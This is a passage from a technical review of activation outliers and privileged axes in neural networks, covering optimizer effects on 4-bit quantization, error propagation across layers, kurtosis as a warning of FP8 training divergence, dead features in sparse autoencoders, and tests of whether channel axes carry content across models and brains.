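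Lower kurtosis usually goes with a higher 4-bit score here, but the model that uses Muon for everything is an exception. Its kurtosis is less than a quarter of the ordinary Muon model's, yet it scores three points lower. The last column, which gives scores with the rotation, is a stronger reason not to rely on kurtosis alone. The Adam model and the ordinary Muon model both have a kurtosis above 1,500, but the rotation, which takes little compute, hardly helps the Adam model (27.2) and greatly improves the Muon model (38.6).

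Muon's benefit also seemed to extend to fine-tuning. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) reported that, on six of eight tasks, models fine-tuned with Muon lost less accuracy under 4-bit quantization than models fine-tuned with Adam. Kurtosis did not fully match this pattern, since the Muon model had slightly higher kurtosis on one of those six tasks.

A correction has since withdrawn these findings. The training software had silently replaced both optimizers with AdamW, so the kurtosis differences given earlier for this study are not evidence about Muon either. If each task were decided by chance, one of the two groups would win at least six of the eight about 29% of the time. According to the correction, quantizing the same model twice can change its scores by several points, more than many of the differences between the groups.

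### Six optimizers at the same loss

In September 2025, Vlassis and colleagues published the broadest test of whether outlier statistics predict quantization damage. They trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters, using the OLMo2 architecture with two small modifications. They used up to six optimizers: AdamW, Muon, Shampoo, SOAP, Scion (whose updates resemble Muon's) and PSGD (which rescales gradients with learned matrices).

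Vlassis and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each optimizer, then compared checkpoints with the same validation loss, so that no model had an advantage before quantization. They rounded the weights and inputs of all linear layers to 4 bits, with a separate step size for every row. Each row of the inputs is one token's activation vector, as in the example above. The table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks after quantization.

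| Parameters | Shampoo | AdamW | Scion | PSGD | Muon | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 40.84 | 40.23 | 42.44 | 42.69 | 41.88 | 43.36 |
| 125 million | 45.68 | 45.15 | 46.04 | 47.39 | 45.23 | 46.35 |
| 350 million | 53.93 | 49.23 | 49.80 | 50.09 | 47.42 | 49.08 |
| 500 million | 55.65 | 55.17 | 52.14 | 54.01 | 50.60 | 50.91 |
| 760 million | 59.26 | 59.22 | 53.74 | 52.11 | 50.00 | 46.22 |
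| 1.5 billion | 63.88 | 62.51 | – | – | 47.75 | – |

Shampoo has the best score at all four sizes above 125 million parameters, although it had the highest MMR and so should have degraded most. Muon had the lowest MMR, yet at 1.5 billion parameters it scores 47.75 against Shampoo's 63.88. At that size, quantization raised the loss from 2.57 for both models to 9.73 for Muon and 3.64 for Shampoo.

Shampoo came first four times, but some of those results are weak evidence of a lead. At 760 million parameters it beats AdamW by only 0.04 points, and at 1.5 billion it had only two competitors. At 500 million it has the best accuracy but the worst loss of the six optimizers, 5.22. Even without these close results, MMR fails as a predictor, because Muon clearly did badly despite its low MMR.

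In the 760-million-parameter models, Vlassis and colleagues found little or no correlation between accuracy after quantization and either MMR or kurtosis. With only six models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 to be distinguishable from chance, so a moderate relationship remains possible. Still, an engineer who chose among these optimizers by MMR would have picked one of the worst.

The differences nearly disappear when the model trains with 4-bit rounding from the start. At 1.5 billion parameters, the model scores 67.34 with Shampoo, 67.08 with Muon and 66.82 with AdamW. The rounding scheme in those runs also applies a Hadamard rotation, so we can't tell whether the rotation or training with rounding protected the Muon model's score.

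### Inherited and new errors

Vlassis and colleagues explain the result by following errors through the network. Let $h_\ell$ be the activations after layer $\ell$ of the original model and $h_\ell^q$ those of the quantized one, with $\Delta_\ell = h_\ell^q - h_\ell$. For a linear layer with weights $W$, let $E$ be the rounding error in the weights and $e$ the one in the activations. Then

$$\Delta_\ell = \underbrace{\left(W + \tfrac12 E\right)\Delta_{\ell-1}}_{\text{inherited}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12 E\left(h_{\ell-1} + h_{\ell-1}^q\right) + e}_{\text{new}}.$$

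The inherited part comes from error already in the layer's input, and the new part comes from rounding the layer itself. The factors of one half come from averaging two equally valid ways to split the error, one that changes the input first and one that changes the layer first.

Squaring the length of $\Delta_\ell$ and dividing by the squared length of $h_\ell$ gives the relative error

$$R_\ell = A_\ell + B_\ell + C_\ell,$$

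where $A_\ell$ comes from the inherited part, $B_\ell$ from the new part, and the interaction $C_\ell$ from the overlap between them. The interaction can be negative. Suppose a layer multiplies a single number by 2, quantization turns the 2 into 1.8, and an input that should be 10 arrives as 11. The output is 19.8 instead of 20. The inherited error is 1.9 and the new error is −2.1, so they nearly cancel.

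In the 760-million-parameter models, the error inherited from earlier layers, $A_\ell$, made up most of the total error at almost every layer. MMR relates to the new error a layer adds when it rounds its input, so even a perfect measure of that new error would miss most of the total.

The gain, $A_\ell / R_{\ell-1}$, matters more. It measures how much a layer amplifies the relative error it receives. A linear layer has a gain above 1 if it stretches the error more than it stretches the activations. Small differences compound, so over 20 layers a constant gain of 1.1 multiplies the error by about 7 and a gain of 1.2 by about 38. Linear layers trained with Muon had the highest gain, and those trained with AdamW and Shampoo had the lowest. Rounding barely changed how far the weight matrices could stretch a vector, so the gain depended almost entirely on the directions of the errors and activations.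 Vlassis and colleagues don't explain why training with Muon leads to a higher gain.

The alternative predictor is the relative error at the end of the network, which correlated strongly with accuracy at 760 million parameters. This is less impressive than predicting damage from kurtosis would be, because computing the relative error requires running the quantized model and comparing it with the original, whereas kurtosis needs only the original. Every inherited error began as a new error in some earlier layer, so reducing outliers throughout a network should still help if its gains stay the same. This may be why rotation works within one model even though MMR fails to rank different ones.

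### Why studies of the same optimizers disagree

These results seem to contradict Park and colleagues, whose Muon model scored three points higher than their Adam model in 4 bits. Vlassis and colleagues found Muon almost 15 points behind AdamW at nearly the same size. Differences in architecture may explain this. OLMo2 normalizes queries and keys, while Llama does not (Hernández-Cano, Garbaya and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale*). He and colleagues found small outliers in blocks with this normalization.

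Park and colleagues' Adam model had such extreme outliers that 4-bit rounding raised its perplexity from 11.4 to about 100,000. If the OLMo2 models had only moderate outliers, differences in gain could have determined the ranking instead. Nobody has tested this by training both architectures with the same optimizers and data.

The results of Vlassis and colleagues also conflict with those of He and colleagues, who found that SOAP greatly reduced kurtosis and the damage from 8-bit quantization. The two studies agree at similar model sizes, since SOAP beats AdamW after quantization in Vlassis and colleagues' models with 50 and 125 million parameters. SOAP falls behind only in their larger models, trailing by 13 points at 760 million parameters. The larger models are also deeper, with 17 blocks instead of 6, so errors can grow over more layers.

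Shampoo's high MMR is harder to explain. By Singh's test Shampoo is rotation equivariant, and symmetry then predicts no unusual channels unless something else in training depends on the axes. Several differences could account for the result:

- **Place of measurement.** He and colleagues averaged kurtosis over layers, while Vlassis and colleagues measured MMR only at the output of the last block. Kurtosis in the last few blocks can behave differently from the rest, as He and colleagues' test with a single LayerNorm showed.
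- **Normalization.** OLMo2 normalizes what each block writes to the residual stream and has a learned gain for every channel. Training can therefore enlarge a channel of the stream directly, whichever optimizer handles the weight matrices.
- **Parameters left to AdamW.** Xu (2026), in *Survey of Optimizers*, notes that practical Muon setups leave many parameters outside the hidden weight matrices to AdamW. Vlassis and colleagues don't specify which parameters, if any, AdamW still trained in their runs. Their models use one matrix for both embedding and output, so AdamW could have influenced both ends of the stream through it.
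- **The version of Shampoo.** Their memory estimate for Shampoo includes a running average of squared gradients for each weight, as in Adam. This version may not be exactly equivariant.

Park and colleagues' table shows that two of these can greatly affect kurtosis. Replacing per-channel gains with a single scale cut it from 1,575 to 67, and training the embeddings without Adam cut it to 361. Vlassis and colleagues don't report a rotated baseline for the Shampoo models, which would show how much of the models' MMR depends on the axes.

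### An early sign of failure in FP8 training

Hernández-Cano and colleagues used kurtosis to monitor training. They trained models with FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, for every matrix multiplication inside the blocks, including those in attention. Their system scaled each tensor to fit the format using the largest values from the previous 1,024 steps, so a sudden outlier could exceed the format's range.

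In one failed run, the kurtosis of the queries, keys and values departed from its usual slow growth after about 3 billion training tokens. The gradient's size began to spike at about 12 billion, and the loss diverged at about 15 billion. An engineer monitoring kurtosis could have stopped the run after about a fifth of the computation it used before diverging.

This result is promising, but it comes from comparing one failed run with one successful run. Hernández-Cano and colleagues give no kurtosis threshold for flagging a run, and they don't report how often kurtosis rises in runs that succeed. Their formula also needs checking before reuse, because the printed version divides the average of $x^4$ by the variance of $x^2$, a ratio that falls as outliers grow. Their description fits the usual version, which divides by the square of the average of $x^2$.

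An early warning is useful because a short test can end before a model diverges. Llama-style models with 390 million parameters diverged after 0.7 billion tokens, those with 1.5 billion parameters after 1.1 billion tokens, and those with 8 billion parameters after 6.6 billion tokens. A larger model can therefore look stable at a token count where a smaller one has already diverged.

Low kurtosis in ordinary training did not guarantee stability either. The Outlier Protected block, which He and colleagues had designed to keep outliers small, also diverged in FP8 after the learned gains on its queries and keys exploded. Holding those gains constant delayed divergence until the learning rate began to fall, and normalizing each block's output as well prevented it. The resulting architecture, called FOG, had much lower kurtosis than a Llama-style model, even though both were trained with AdamW.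 One 1.5-billion-parameter version ran for 420 billion tokens without diverging.

### Dead features in sparse autoencoders

Outliers also cause problems for sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to look for meaningful directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers call a feature dead if it never activates on any input. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) found that sparse autoencoders with the same settings had almost no dead features for GPT-2 but 72% for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

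The cause is a large average activation. Let $\mu$ be the mean activation vector and $w_i$ the direction that feature $i$ responds to. Before the autoencoder applies its nonlinearity, the feature's value is

$$w_i\cdot x = w_i\cdot\mu + w_i\cdot(x-\mu).$$

Suppose one channel is always near 1,000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If a feature has a weight of −0.01 on that channel, the channel contributes about −10 to the feature's input, and the other channels can almost never bring the total above zero. The ReLU then sets the feature to zero on every input, so it receives no gradient of its own. A feature with a weight of +0.01 instead activates on every input.

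Simon and colleagues measure the imbalance by $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert/\lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviations of the channels. For 100,000 inputs, they derive the share of features that ReLU blocks at the start of training as

$$\Phi(-4.26/\gamma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The formula gives about 0.001% at $\gamma = 1$, 20% at $\gamma = 5$ and 39% at $\gamma = 15$, roughly the value for AlphaFold3. Many autoencoders also keep only the $k$ strongest features for each input, which kills more. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation of $\gamma$ with dead features was 0.82 for those that ReLU blocks and 0.89 for those that lose this competition.

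Rotation changes neither $\lVert\mu\rVert$ nor $\lVert\sigma\rVert$, so $\gamma$ can't detect special axes. The earlier example with an offset of 30 in one of 1,000 noisy channels has a pooled kurtosis of 227, but its $\gamma$ is only 0.95 and ReLU would block almost no features. If every channel instead had an offset of 15, kurtosis would be about 1 and $\gamma$ would be 15. Simon and colleagues attribute the feature deaths to outlier channels, which did produce the large means in the models they studied. But their formula implies that a large mean spread over all channels would have the same effect.

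They distinguish these channels from spikes on individual tokens, which they believe kurtosis measures. Within-axis kurtosis does measure those spikes, but a large, nearly constant channel can make the kurtosis of channel RMS very high.

Subtracting the mean before training confirmed the explanation. It reduced the share of features dead at the start from 98% to under 5% for AlphaFold3, and from 83% to nearly zero for the protein model ESM3. With centering, an ESM3 autoencoder with 2,048 features captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentered one with 8,192 features. Centering failed only for the genomic model Evo1, where 73% of features stayed dead at the start. Four of the 4,096 principal components of its activations held 99% of the variance, so few features could compete. Rescaling the components to equal variance eliminated the remaining dead features.

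## 2024 to 2026: testing whether the axes carry content

Randomly reassigning a layer's activation vectors to different tokens leaves every kurtosis and max-to-median ratio unchanged, because these statistics depend only on the values in the vectors. After the reassignment, though, no channel carries any information about its token. High kurtosis therefore can't show that an axis has content, and an outlier channel that is nearly constant across tokens has almost none.

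Researchers test whether the axes carry content by comparing them with something outside the layer, such as grammatical labels, another network's neurons or brain recordings. They find the axis that best matches each target, then rotate the layer at random and search again. If the native axes are arbitrary, both searches should find equally good matches on average.

Suppose a layer has two neurons of equal variance, where the first follows the target exactly and the second is unrelated to it. The best axis then has a correlation of 1 with the target. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, each has a correlation of 0.71, and the best axis averages 0.90 over all rotations. The difference between 1 and 0.90 is the evidence that the native axes are special for this target. Bau and colleagues made this kind of comparison with labeled images in 2017, and researchers extended it to language models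 from 2024.

### Neurons that recur across random seeds

A neuron that reappears in a separately trained network is unlikely to be an accident of one coordinate system. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for such neurons among the MLP hidden neurons of five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. The elementwise nonlinearity already singles out the axes in these layers. For each neuron in one model, they computed its correlation with every neuron in the other four models over 100 million tokens, and kept the highest value for each model.

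The highest of many correlations can be large even if the axes are arbitrary. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after multiplying each layer's activations in the other copies by a random Gaussian matrix. This is close to a random rotation, apart from a change of scale that doesn't affect correlations. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, two rows of such a matrix typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 in magnitude. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is

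$$\varrho_i = \frac14\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\right),$$

where $m$ runs over the other four copies, $\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of copy $m$, and $\bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation with its rotated axis $j$.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they acknowledge that no threshold is principled. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed (about 1.3%). The share was similar in Pythia-160M (1.26%) and higher in GPT-2 Small (4.16%). This fits *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023), which reported that separately trained networks "do not converge to a unique basis". But a neuron that fails the test may still respond to a real feature, such as one that the other copies divide between two neurons.

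Gurnee and colleagues measured within-axis kurtosis just before the nonlinearity, so the nonlinearity couldn't have produced a high value. Universal neurons had very high kurtosis for their layer, while other neurons were usually near 3, the value for a Gaussian. Universal neurons were also inactive on most tokens and occasionally had large positive values, as expected if each detects one rare feature.

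Several hundred automated tests showed what many of the universal neurons detected. The most common kind responded to a single word or part of a word. Others responded when the previous token contained a comma, or to plurals, negation or places in Japan. For 18 of the 26 letters, at least one neuron responded most strongly to that letter and somewhat less to tokens beginning with it.

Recurrence and high kurtosis don't guarantee interesting content. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons that responded to the token marking the beginning of a text. Such a neuron can recur in every copy of the model and have very high within-axis kurtosis, but it indicates only that a text has started.

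### Moving the activation function to other axes

In an ordinary MLP, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, so it acts along the neurons' axes. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) separated the function's directions from the neurons' axes by training small autoencoders that apply tanh along chosen directions instead. Autoencoders are networks that learn to reproduce an image after passing it through a narrow layer. One of Bird's networks had 24 neurons and 48 chosen directions.

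To find where the activation vectors clustered, Bird swept a cone through the space like a spotlight:

1. Rescale every activation vector to length 1, giving $\hat x_t$ for image $t$.
2. Pick two of the activation function's directions, $b_\alpha$ and $b_\beta$, which together define a plane.
3. Point the spotlight along $b_\alpha$ and turn it within the plane by an angle $\theta$. Its new direction is $R(\theta)\,b_\alpha$, where $R(\theta)$ is the rotation matrix for that turn.
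4. Compute the fraction of activation vectors inside the cone:

$$f(\theta) = \frac1n\,\#\{t : \hat x_t\cdot R(\theta)\,b_\alpha \ge \epsilon\}.$$

5. Repeat for angles through a full turn, and for every pair of directions.

Bird mostly used $\epsilon = 0.9$, which gives a cone that extends 26 degrees from its center. In 24 dimensions, a random direction has about a 5 in 10 billion chance of falling inside. If activations cluster around the activation function's directions, $f(\theta)$ rises as the cone passes each one.

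The fraction was close to zero before training. After training, it peaked at the activation function's directions, and in some planes the peaks included around 90% of the dataset. Bird also tested a network with 10 neurons and 20 directions and found no comparable pattern when the spotlight followed random directions or the neurons' own axes.

Bird trained the autoencoders using gradient descent with momentum and no normalization, so neither Adam nor LayerNorm could have determined the directions. No activation function came immediately before the measured layer, so the clusters had to come from the learned weights. This is good evidence that an activation function can determine which axes a representation aligns with. But the tests used only small image autoencoders, and transformers don't apply an activation function directly to the channels of the residual stream.

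Bird also presents preliminary evidence about the axes' content. In a larger autoencoder, most activations for ships and airplanes lay toward one end of an axis, while most for frogs and horses lay toward the other. Bird interprets this as a contrast between sky or water and woodland. Another axis separated dogs, frogs and cars from airplanes and trucks, and Bird suggests that it detects eyes and misidentifies headlights as eyes. Bird picked these examples by hand and labeled the axes after seeing the results, so this evidence has much the same weakness as Szegedy and colleagues' visual judgments.

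### Shared axes in vision, hearing and the brain

Many standard methods for comparing two networks, or a network with a brain, are unaffected by rotations and so can't detect shared axes. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) introduces a measure that depends on the axes but not on their order. It pairs neurons that respond similarly to the same inputs. When one network has more neurons than the other, the measure divides each neuron's weight among several partners.

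In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2025, published in full in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues applied axis-sensitive methods to brain recordings and to convolutional networks trained on natural images or sounds. They found that the axes were consistent across individual people or animals, across networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks for the same sense. The networks had never received information about which categories matter to people, so human labels can't be the only source of the agreement. They also report that the native axes let a system represent its inputs with fewer active neurons and less downstream wiring.

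Members of the same group then tested whether shared axes improve performance. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 small image classifiers with a loss term that either rewarded or penalized matching the axes of a reference network. At every layer they tested, networks classified images more accurately when matching was rewarded than when it was penalized, and the difference was larger in deeper layers.

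However, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the axes, because the matching measure also depends on which images a layer represents as similar. The reward could have taught a network useful similarity structure from the reference, and the penalty could have pushed it away from that structure. Rewarding a second group of networks for matching a rotated copy of the reference would separate the two effects, because rotation preserves the structure and changes only the axes.

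### Matching language models axis by axis

De Varda and colleagues extended this approach to the residual streams of 12 language models from six families. Three of the models use Mamba, an architecture without attention. In the main tests, they represented each of 627 sentences by the average of its tokens' activation vectors.

Their matching score compares a source table $X$, such as one model's activations, with a target table $Y$, which may come from another model, a brain or a list of labels. Each row corresponds to a sentence. For every column of $Y$, de Varda and colleagues find the column of $X$ with the highest absolute correlation on a training set. They then compute the correlation between the two columns on held-out sentences, reversing its sign if the training correlation was negative, and average over the columns of $Y$. Several target columns may share a source column.

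The held-out sentences are essential because, with 376 training sentences, the best of 768 unrelated columns would reach a correlation of about 0.17 by chance. On new sentences, the correlation for such a chance match averages zero.

They compute the score for the native axes and fractional rotations $Q^\alpha$, which Bau and colleagues had also used. A rotation in many dimensions consists of separate turns in perpendicular planes, and $Q^\alpha$ multiplies the angle of each turn by $\alpha$. If $Q$ turns one plane by 120 degrees, $Q^{0.5}$ turns it by 60. If the axes are arbitrary, the score should stay constant as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1.

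The first test compared Pythia-160M with each of the 11 other models and with a copy of itself trained from a different seed. A full rotation lowered the average score from 0.27 in the native basis to 0.25. The drop averaged 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027) and occurred in all 12 pairs. The copy had the highest native score, 0.30, but its drop was similar to the others. This consistency makes chance an unlikely explanation, though the 12 results aren't independent because every pair includes Pythia-160M.

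A score of 0.25 after rotation may seem high for random axes. But a random axis picks up part of every strong pattern in the data. Suppose a target follows one pattern that supplies a fraction $f$ of the layer's total variance, with the rest spread thinly over many directions. The correlation of a random axis with the target is then about

$$\frac{\sqrt f\,g}{\sqrt{f g^2 + 1 - f}},$$

where $g$ is a standard Gaussian number. The largest of 768 such numbers is about 3.4 in magnitude, so a pattern with 2% of the variance gives the best axis a correlation of about 0.44. A pattern with only 1/768 of the variance gives 0.12. Models trained on similar text probably share strong patterns, and most of the native score of 0.27 needs nothing more.

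The average also doesn't show how the agreement is distributed across channels. A drop of 0.021 could come from a small effect on every channel, or from a drop of 0.5 on about 4% of channels and none on the rest. The second case would resemble Gurnee and colleagues' result for MLP neurons, where a small minority recurred strongly. Scores for individual channels would show which case is closer.

### Brain responses and linguistic features

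The second test used brain scans of people reading the same 627 sentences in two experiments. Its targets were voxels (small blocks of brain tissue) in regions that respond to language. Rotation reduced the average score from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. All 12 models scored lower after rotation in both experiments.

These correlations are low partly because brain scans are noisy. Even in the most reliable voxels, which de Varda and colleagues selected without using the models, responses to the same sentences in two sessions correlated at only 0.089 and 0.131 on average. After averaging three sessions, a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of only about 0.5. A best-matching channel with a correlation of 0.07 therefore explains little of even the reliable signal.

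The second experiment's result also depends on how the score treats negative correlations. The native axes' advantage became marginal when de Varda and colleagues chose matches by signed correlation, as Khosla and colleagues had done. They attribute this to the late layers of GPT-2 XL, where every channel varies in the same direction along one shared pattern. Rotated axes follow this pattern with mixed signs, so unlike the native axes, they can match voxels of either sign. No random rotation would give all 1,600 channels the same sign, so the pattern is evidence that the native axes are special, even though it lowered their score.

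The third test used linguistic features as targets, because agreement with another model or a brain doesn't show what an axis responds to. Some targets were labels for pairs of correct and incorrect examples, such as "caterpillars, and other insects" against "caterpillars, and other gems". Others were people's ratings of 13,372 words. The last column of the table gives the score after a rotation that de Varda and colleagues trained to maximize it.

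| Feature | Average drop after random rotation | Models with a drop | Score with trained rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endings of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.678 |
| Grammar, 12 kinds of sentence pair | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.778 |
| Category membership | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.590 |
| Ratings for six senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.598 |
| Ratings for emotion | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.603 |

These results are the most direct evidence that residual channels carry content, because they relate single channels to properties that people can name. However, the channels may track something less specific than the labels. Incorrect sentences are usually less probable than correct ones, so a channel that tracks how surprising a text is could match all three kinds of correct-or-incorrect label. This objection applies less to the word ratings.

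### How much better the axes could be

To find the best rotation, de Varda and colleagues wrote it as $Q = \exp(S)$, where $S$ is a matrix with $S^\top = -S$. Every such matrix gives a rotation, because

$$\exp(S)^\top = \exp(S^\top) = \exp(-S) = \exp(S)^{-1}.$$

They could therefore adjust $S$ by gradient descent without checking at each step that $Q$ was still orthogonal. They started the search from the native axes and used held-out sentences to choose when to stop.

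In all 12 models, the trained rotation matched every target better than the native axes did. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the coordinates partially canonical, meaning that the native axes match the targets better than random axes do, but not as well as some other axes can.

For linguistic features, a rotation trained on one label only has to point one axis along the direction that best predicts that label. The optimum is therefore essentially the performance of a linear probe, a standard tool that looks for a feature along any direction, so a high value is not very surprising. De Varda and colleagues also trained one rotation for all the features together, and its scores were within 0.015 of the separate ones. That rotation had to place axes for only 23 labels and ratings in streams of at least 768 channels, so it had many more axes than it needed. The gap in the table therefore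 confirms that these features lie along directions that are mostly not channels.

The native axes do relatively better when the targets are voxels. For all voxels in the language regions, the scores for random, native and trained axes were 0.037, 0.044 and 0.057 in the first experiment and 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067 in the second. In both, the native score was about a third of the way from the random score to the trained one.

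De Varda and colleagues write that the native axes of the vision and hearing networks studied by Khosla and colleagues were much closer to optimal. They suggest that language makes a model reuse the same channels for many properties at once, from grammar to meaning, but they haven't tested this explanation.

### Could channel size explain the drop?

A drop after rotation can also occur because some channels vary much more than others. Correlation ignores a channel's scale, so in the native basis a high-variance channel affects only its own matches. Rotating the raw activations adds part of that channel to every axis.

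Suppose one of $d$ uncorrelated channels has a standard deviation of $s$ and the others have a standard deviation of 1. After a random rotation, the large channel typically supplies a share

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + d}$$

of each axis's variance. With 768 channels and $s = 28$, that is about half. For a target unrelated to the large channel, every correlation then shrinks by a factor of about $\sqrt{1/2}$, or 0.71. This happens even if the target's direction is completely random among the other 767 channels. The test would then detect only that one channel is unusually large, which kurtosis already shows.

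A much smaller outlier could produce a drop like the one between language models, from 0.27 to 0.25. That drop requires a share of about 14%, which a single channel would have if its standard deviation were 11 times that of the others. In practice the outlier would have to be somewhat larger, because the matching can favor rotated axes that happen to contain little of it.

Standardizing each channel to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before rotating prevents this problem, but standardizing only afterwards doesn't. De Varda and colleagues write in their supplement that they standardized the columns after splitting the data, and they describe the rotations in the next sentence. This suggests that they standardized first, but they don't specify the order. Other researchers can check it in the public code. If they rotated first, the drops in matching scores are weaker evidence that the axes carry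 content than they appear.

Gurnee and colleagues' rotated baseline mixes raw neuron activations, so it has the same potential problem. Their main result is safer, because an excess correlation above 0.5 requires the average correlation with actual neurons to exceed 0.5 too, and a baseline that is too low can't raise that correlation.

Massive activations would have distorted the language-model comparison even more. De Varda and colleagues found that the first token, and the last token when it was punctuation or a special token, often had vectors orders of magnitude longer than the rest. These vectors inflated the results, so the team excluded those tokens before averaging.

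The inflation could arise, for example, from a channel that equals 1,000 on the first token and stays near zero elsewhere. Its average would depend on sentence length, at about 100 for a sentence of 10 tokens and 50 for a sentence of 20, and a similar channel in another model would match it almost perfectly. Excluding the first token removes this effect, but not the effect of channels that vary widely on ordinary tokens.

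### Kurtosis of readout weights

De Varda and colleagues also used kurtosis to measure how linguistic content is distributed across channels. They trained a linear readout to predict each linguistic feature from a layer's channels, then measured the excess kurtosis of the readout's weights. A high value means that the prediction relies mostly on a few channels.

They standardized the channels first, because weights otherwise depend on scale. For example, two channels with standard deviations of 100 and 1 would need weights of 0.01 and 1 to contribute equally to the prediction, so the weights would look very uneven despite the equal contributions.

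The readout was a ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. Its weights are

$$w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

where $y$ is the feature and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Replacing $X$ by $XQ$ changes the weights to $Q^\top w$, so rotating standardized channels simply rotates the weight vector. By the earlier formula for random directions, the excess kurtosis of the rotated weights should then be almost exactly 0.

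In every model, the weights for both the labels and the word ratings were more concentrated in the native basis than after random rotations. The order of standardizing and rotating matters less here than for the matching scores. Suppose de Varda and colleagues had mistakenly rotated first, and one huge channel that is useless for the prediction dominated every rotated axis. With a weak penalty, each rotated weight would then behave like a product of two independent Gaussian variables, which has an excess kurtosis of 6. This would have made the test harder to pass, because the native weights would have had to exceed a higher baseline.

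De Varda and colleagues conclude that a model reads each feature from a small subset of channels. But they trained the readouts separately, and the model's later layers may use other channels. Removing the heavily weighted channels and measuring the effect on the model's grammar would test their conclusion more directly.

### When the shared axes appear

To see whether training creates the shared axes, de Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models with different seeds at 29 points in training, using five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Before training, the native score exceeded the rotated one by an average of 0.003, too little to distinguish from zero. By the end of training, the difference was 0.014, and it had grown at all five sizes. Most of the growth came after about 60 billion tokens.

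In the four larger sizes, the gap between native and rotated scores slowly widened during training, while both scores peaked early, after 500 to 2,000 steps, then fell and partly recovered. The gap therefore didn't simply follow overall similarity between the models. Training accounts for most of it, but outlier channels also develop during training, so the gap's growth doesn't rule out an effect of channel size.

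The theorem of Yamins and Nayebi predicts shared axes for MLP neurons but not for the residual stream. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may connect the two through the weights that carry each MLP neuron's output to the residual channels. A channel that came to receive most of its input from a few neurons would respond to much the same things as they do, and would recur across models if those neurons did. Researchers could test this by checking whether the residual channels that recur across models get most of their input from universal neurons.
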